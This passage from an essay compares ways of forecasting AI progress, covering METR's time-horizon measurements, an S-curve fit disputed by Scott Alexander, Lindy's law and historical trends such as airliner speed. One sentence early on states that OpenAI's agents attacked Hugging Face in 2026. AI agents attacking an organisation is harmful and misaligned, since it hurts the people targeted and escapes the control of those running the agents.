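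He was badly wrong about AI. He described a simulated worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art in simulating intelligence, and said that serious AI researchers would call progress "slow and linear". Yet in 2012 three researchers in Toronto had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network they trained on two graphics cards. Training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training Grok 4 in 2025 took about a billion times as much.

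Cegłowski had the hardware facts right. He noted that programmers were still struggling to use multiple cores, but neural networks turned out to be very well suited to running on many cores. His argument that computers were "good enough" covered only what people already did with them.

He also mocked Elon Musk for warning that AI might do something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in 2024 without an obvious example, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two years later.

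### The S-curve of February 2026

By 2026 the argument had moved to what AI systems can do. Progress there can speed up or slow down independently of chips, electricity and money. For example, more hardware may achieve little if existing methods stop working.

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability by timing people on software tasks and giving models the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

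In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania disputed that this growth was exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had led the field between GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They estimated the curve's ceiling, steepness and position from the data.

The best-fitting S-curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted an S-curve and found a midpoint far in the future.

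An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, so an estimate of the midpoint implies a ceiling. METR's estimated time horizons at the time were about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, released in August. The curve must therefore have been at roughly an hour and 40 minutes at its midpoint in early June, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

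Ge and colleagues reached a different result from METR largely because they measured errors differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20 percent miss counts the same for any model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 20 percent miss is 32 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon and 0.8 minutes for one with a 4-minute horizon. Because the method squares the errors, the miss on the 160-minute model counts 1,600 times as much. The curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, which have the longest horizons. Their S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because METR had not tried to minimise squared error in the horizon itself.

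They also built a model with two components:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where h is the horizon, d the model's release date, b the ability of the basic language model, r what training in step-by-step reasoning adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The two abilities each follow their own S-curve. They put the midpoint for basic ability at 21 November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026. A product of S-curves keeps growing quickly as long as a new one takes off in time, much like an envelope curve, and they proved that it levels off after the last one passes its midpoint. On this account, progress would soon slow unless researchers found something as important as reasoning. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and they still considered it plausible.

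### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that every exponential eventually bends, but not that it is likely to bend when someone analyses it. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. The International Energy Agency made the same mistake year after year with the growth of solar power. Alexander ranked the S-curve by Ge and colleagues first in his "hall of fame" of such errors.

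Aircraft speed was his example of a trend that did stop. In his account, the speed record rose through three or four generations of engines until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody wanted to pay for a successor. He thought a good engineer and a good economist could have foreseen this. But the SR-71, which holds the record, had turbojets that worked only partly like ramjets at top speed, and uncrewed ramjet test vehicles had passed Mach 4 in the 1950s. The lack of a customer mattered more than the limit of the engine, so his account got the mechanism wrong even with fifty years of hindsight.

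Later models went far above the fitted S-curve. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data set, and METR put its horizon at about five hours. That was already well above the curve's implied ceiling when Ge and colleagues published their paper. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same week as the paper, and emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives its horizon as around 12 hours. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, beyond what METR's tasks could measure reliably.

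Some of the difference comes from changes in the test. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower horizons by another 10 to 15 percent. These changes are too small to bring 12 hours close to three hours.

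The two-part model has fared better, mainly because nobody has been able to test it. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and METR's series ended in May, before the two diverged. Both projections were too low during that period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so doubling every seven months would have given about three and a quarter hours a year later, but the actual horizon was 12 hours. *Position*, a version of the paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, still puts the midpoint of the simple S-curve in the past.

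Those on Alexander's side also shouldn't claim too much from a few data points. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos marked a lasting acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025.

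The shape of the curve also depends on the unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The paper does not dispute the exponential growth in horizons. But as the essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, progress that looks exponential in time horizons looks like a straight line on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. So a midpoint on one scale may not exist on the other.

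### Why early data don't fix the ceiling

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. Each row of the table compares them when exponential growth without a ceiling would have reached the value in the left column.

| Exponential | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 8% |
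| 20 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 | 450% |

The lower curve passes its midpoint when the exponential reaches about 100. Until shortly before then, the curves are hard to tell apart, although one will end up ten times as high as the other.

Forecasting is harder than the table suggests, because forecasters must also estimate the growth rate from the same data. If the growth rate of the curve with the higher ceiling is 6 percent lower, both curves pass through 1 and 20 and never differ by more than 7 percent between those points. METR's 95 percent range for GPT-5's time horizon ran from about one hour to almost four and a half hours. With errors that large, forecasters could not detect a tenfold difference in the ceiling until well after the forecast would have been useful.

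Choosing an S-curve over an exponential is not enough to date the end of a trend. An S-curve always has a ceiling, but the data barely determine its height, and small decisions such as how to measure errors can move the curve's midpoint by years.

### Three rules for dating an end

The simplest rule is to assume that the trend continues. This gives no end date and can also be too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes forecasts for 2026 that a METR researcher made on 14 January. Within weeks, the researcher found those for software engineering "much too conservative". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar error for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected a time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They think GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes that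 September.

Another rule assumes that a trend has lasted about half its life. Alexander recommends it for people who know nothing about what drives a trend, and calls it Lindy's law. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

T ÷ (T + t)

The formula gives a trend that has lasted T years a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another T. The middle half of outcomes runs from T ÷ 3 to 3T more years, and the middle 90 percent from T ÷ 19 to 19T. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so he gets a median of seven more years and a 22 percent chance of less than two.

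| Trend | Median end | Middle half | Middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed in 1958, counted from the DC-3 (1936) | 1980 | 1965–2024 | 1959–2376 |
| Airliner speed in 1958, counted from the Wright brothers (1903) | 2013 | 1976–2123 | 1961–3003 |
| AI training compute in 2026, counted from 2020 | 2032 | 2028–2044 | 2026–2140 |
| AI training compute in 2026, counted from 2012 | 2040 | 2031–2068 | 2027–2292 |

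Cruising speed stopped rising in 1958, a date outside even the rule's 90 percent ranges. The rule assumes that the forecaster looks at a trend at a random moment in its life. But people are most interested in a trend just after a spectacular success, such as the first jet airliners, and that success may be the trend's last. AI in 2026 could be in the same position.

The starting date matters too, and choosing one requires a view about the mechanism. Someone who thinks today's growth began with neural networks on graphics cards will count from 2012, and someone who thinks it began with large language models will count from about 2020, so their median dates will be eight years apart.

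The rule also leaves out what is known about costs. If the cost of a training run kept growing 3.7-fold a year, a run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $130 trillion in 2035, more than the world produces in a year. Growth therefore cannot continue at the present pace until the median date of 2040 unless computing gets cheaper much faster.

That calculation is a small example of studying the mechanism: finding out what drives the trend, what could stop it and how far away that is. It works better for fast trends than for slow ones. If a forecaster gets the ceiling wrong, the error in the date is roughly

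doubling time × log₂(error in the ceiling)

Forecasters can be very unsure how large AI training runs will eventually become and still know roughly when their growth must slow, because training compute grows so quickly. A tenfold error in estimating a trend's limit shifts when the trend would reach it by 3.3 doublings. That is 17 months for AI training compute, which doubles every 5.2 months, but 48 years for airliner speed, which doubled about every 14 years from the DC-3 to the 707. Epoch AI's estimate of the largest training run that electricity would allow by 2030 spans a hundredfold range, but compute growing fivefold a year would cross that range in less than three years.

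Forecasters can date the end of a trend in capabilities only if they understand what produces those capabilities. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, predicts that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A developer can multiply a small part of its budget very quickly, but once that part is large, it can grow only about as fast as the total. METR's series ended too early to show such a slowdown, but the forecast gives a reason that outsiders could check if developers disclosed their spending.

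### The three rules in 1965

To show how these rules would have done in 1965, the table extends four trends by twenty years, at 4.9 percent a year for speed, 1.4 percent for energy, about 10 percent for the distance record since 1961, and a doubling every year for chips.

| Trend | 1965 | Extended to 1985 | What happened by 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruising speed, knots | 525 | 1,370 | about 500 |
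| US energy use per person, kilowatts | 9.3 | 12.3 | about 10.5 |
| Farthest crewed flight, kilometres | about 500 | a few thousand | 400,000 in 1970, only low orbit after 1972 |
| Components on a chip | 60 | 63 million | about 2 million |

Simply extending the trend worked best for energy use, where the forecast was less than 20 percent too high after twenty years. For the Moon landings, the forecast was far too low and did not include their end. For chips, it correctly predicted continued growth but was about thirty times too high because the doubling time lengthened.

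Applied in 1965, the half-life rule would have done very well on spaceflight. Crews had been flying for four years, which gives a median end of 1969, and the distance record stopped rising in 1970. For airliner speed, counted from the DC-3, the rule gives a median of 1994, but the trend was already over. Energy use per person had been growing since about 1897, which gives a median of 2033, sixty years after the actual peak. Chips had been gaining components for about six years, which gives a median of 1971. The rule's ranges are wide enough to contain most of these outcomes, but an airline or a chip maker could hardly have used them for planning.

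Someone who studied the mechanisms behind spaceflight and computing would have forecast the right direction for both. NASA depended on one customer and one goal with a deadline, Congress had stopped raising its appropriation, and its spending had already exceeded 4 percent of the federal budget. In computing, Landauer's result showed that physics left enormous room for improvement, and falling prices were bringing in new buyers.

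The end of the speed trend was harder to predict. Engineers understood wave drag, the slightly faster Convair 990 had sold poorly, and many people in Oklahoma City had just told interviewers that they couldn't live with sonic booms. But fuel was cheap, four governments were backing supersonic airliners, and the FAA knew all of this when it forecast 500 sales. For energy use, looking at the causes of growth would probably have misled a forecaster. Most American homes still lacked air conditioning, which suggested further growth, and nobody could have deduced the 1973 oil embargo from the facts of 1965.

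Forecasts based on the mechanism behind a trend come out ahead, but hindsight makes them look better than they were, because it is easy now to pick out the facts that turned out to matter. Expert knowledge alone was not enough, since RAND's panels knew a great deal about rockets and still expected a Moon base by 1984.

### Which methods have done better

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) compared forecasting methods on a much larger sample of 769 forecasts, each for at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between the 1960s and 2000. Mullins and her colleagues could verify 435 of them and dropped 12 with extreme errors, leaving 423 for their statistical tests. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years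 early or late.

| Method | Verified forecasts | Succeeded | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Judging trends without a numerical fit | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 1 |

Another 15 forecasts came from methods with too few cases to judge. Extending measured trends did significantly better than scenarios or experts, but its lead over models could easily have been chance. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time. She tested only whether each method did significantly *worse* than that, so her test doesn't support her conclusion that every method beat guessing, and experts succeeded only 16 percent of the time.

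Mullins had too few documents to tell how much a forecast's success depended on the method and how much on the people who used it. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study. Among the documents that extended measured trends, 68 percent of the forecasts in a NASA study succeeded, compared with 43 percent in a UN study of urban growth and 20 percent in a UN study of agriculture. Mullins also found that forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as ten-year forecasts, but her scoring favours long forecasts, since a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success.

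Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes other faults of the study in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. The scoring treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. For example, NASA forecast in 1975 that its deep-space stations would have a certain set of antennas in 1985, and Mullins's team marked this wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. The scoring was even less suited to forecasts that something would *not* happen, and forecasts that a trend will stop often take that form. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.
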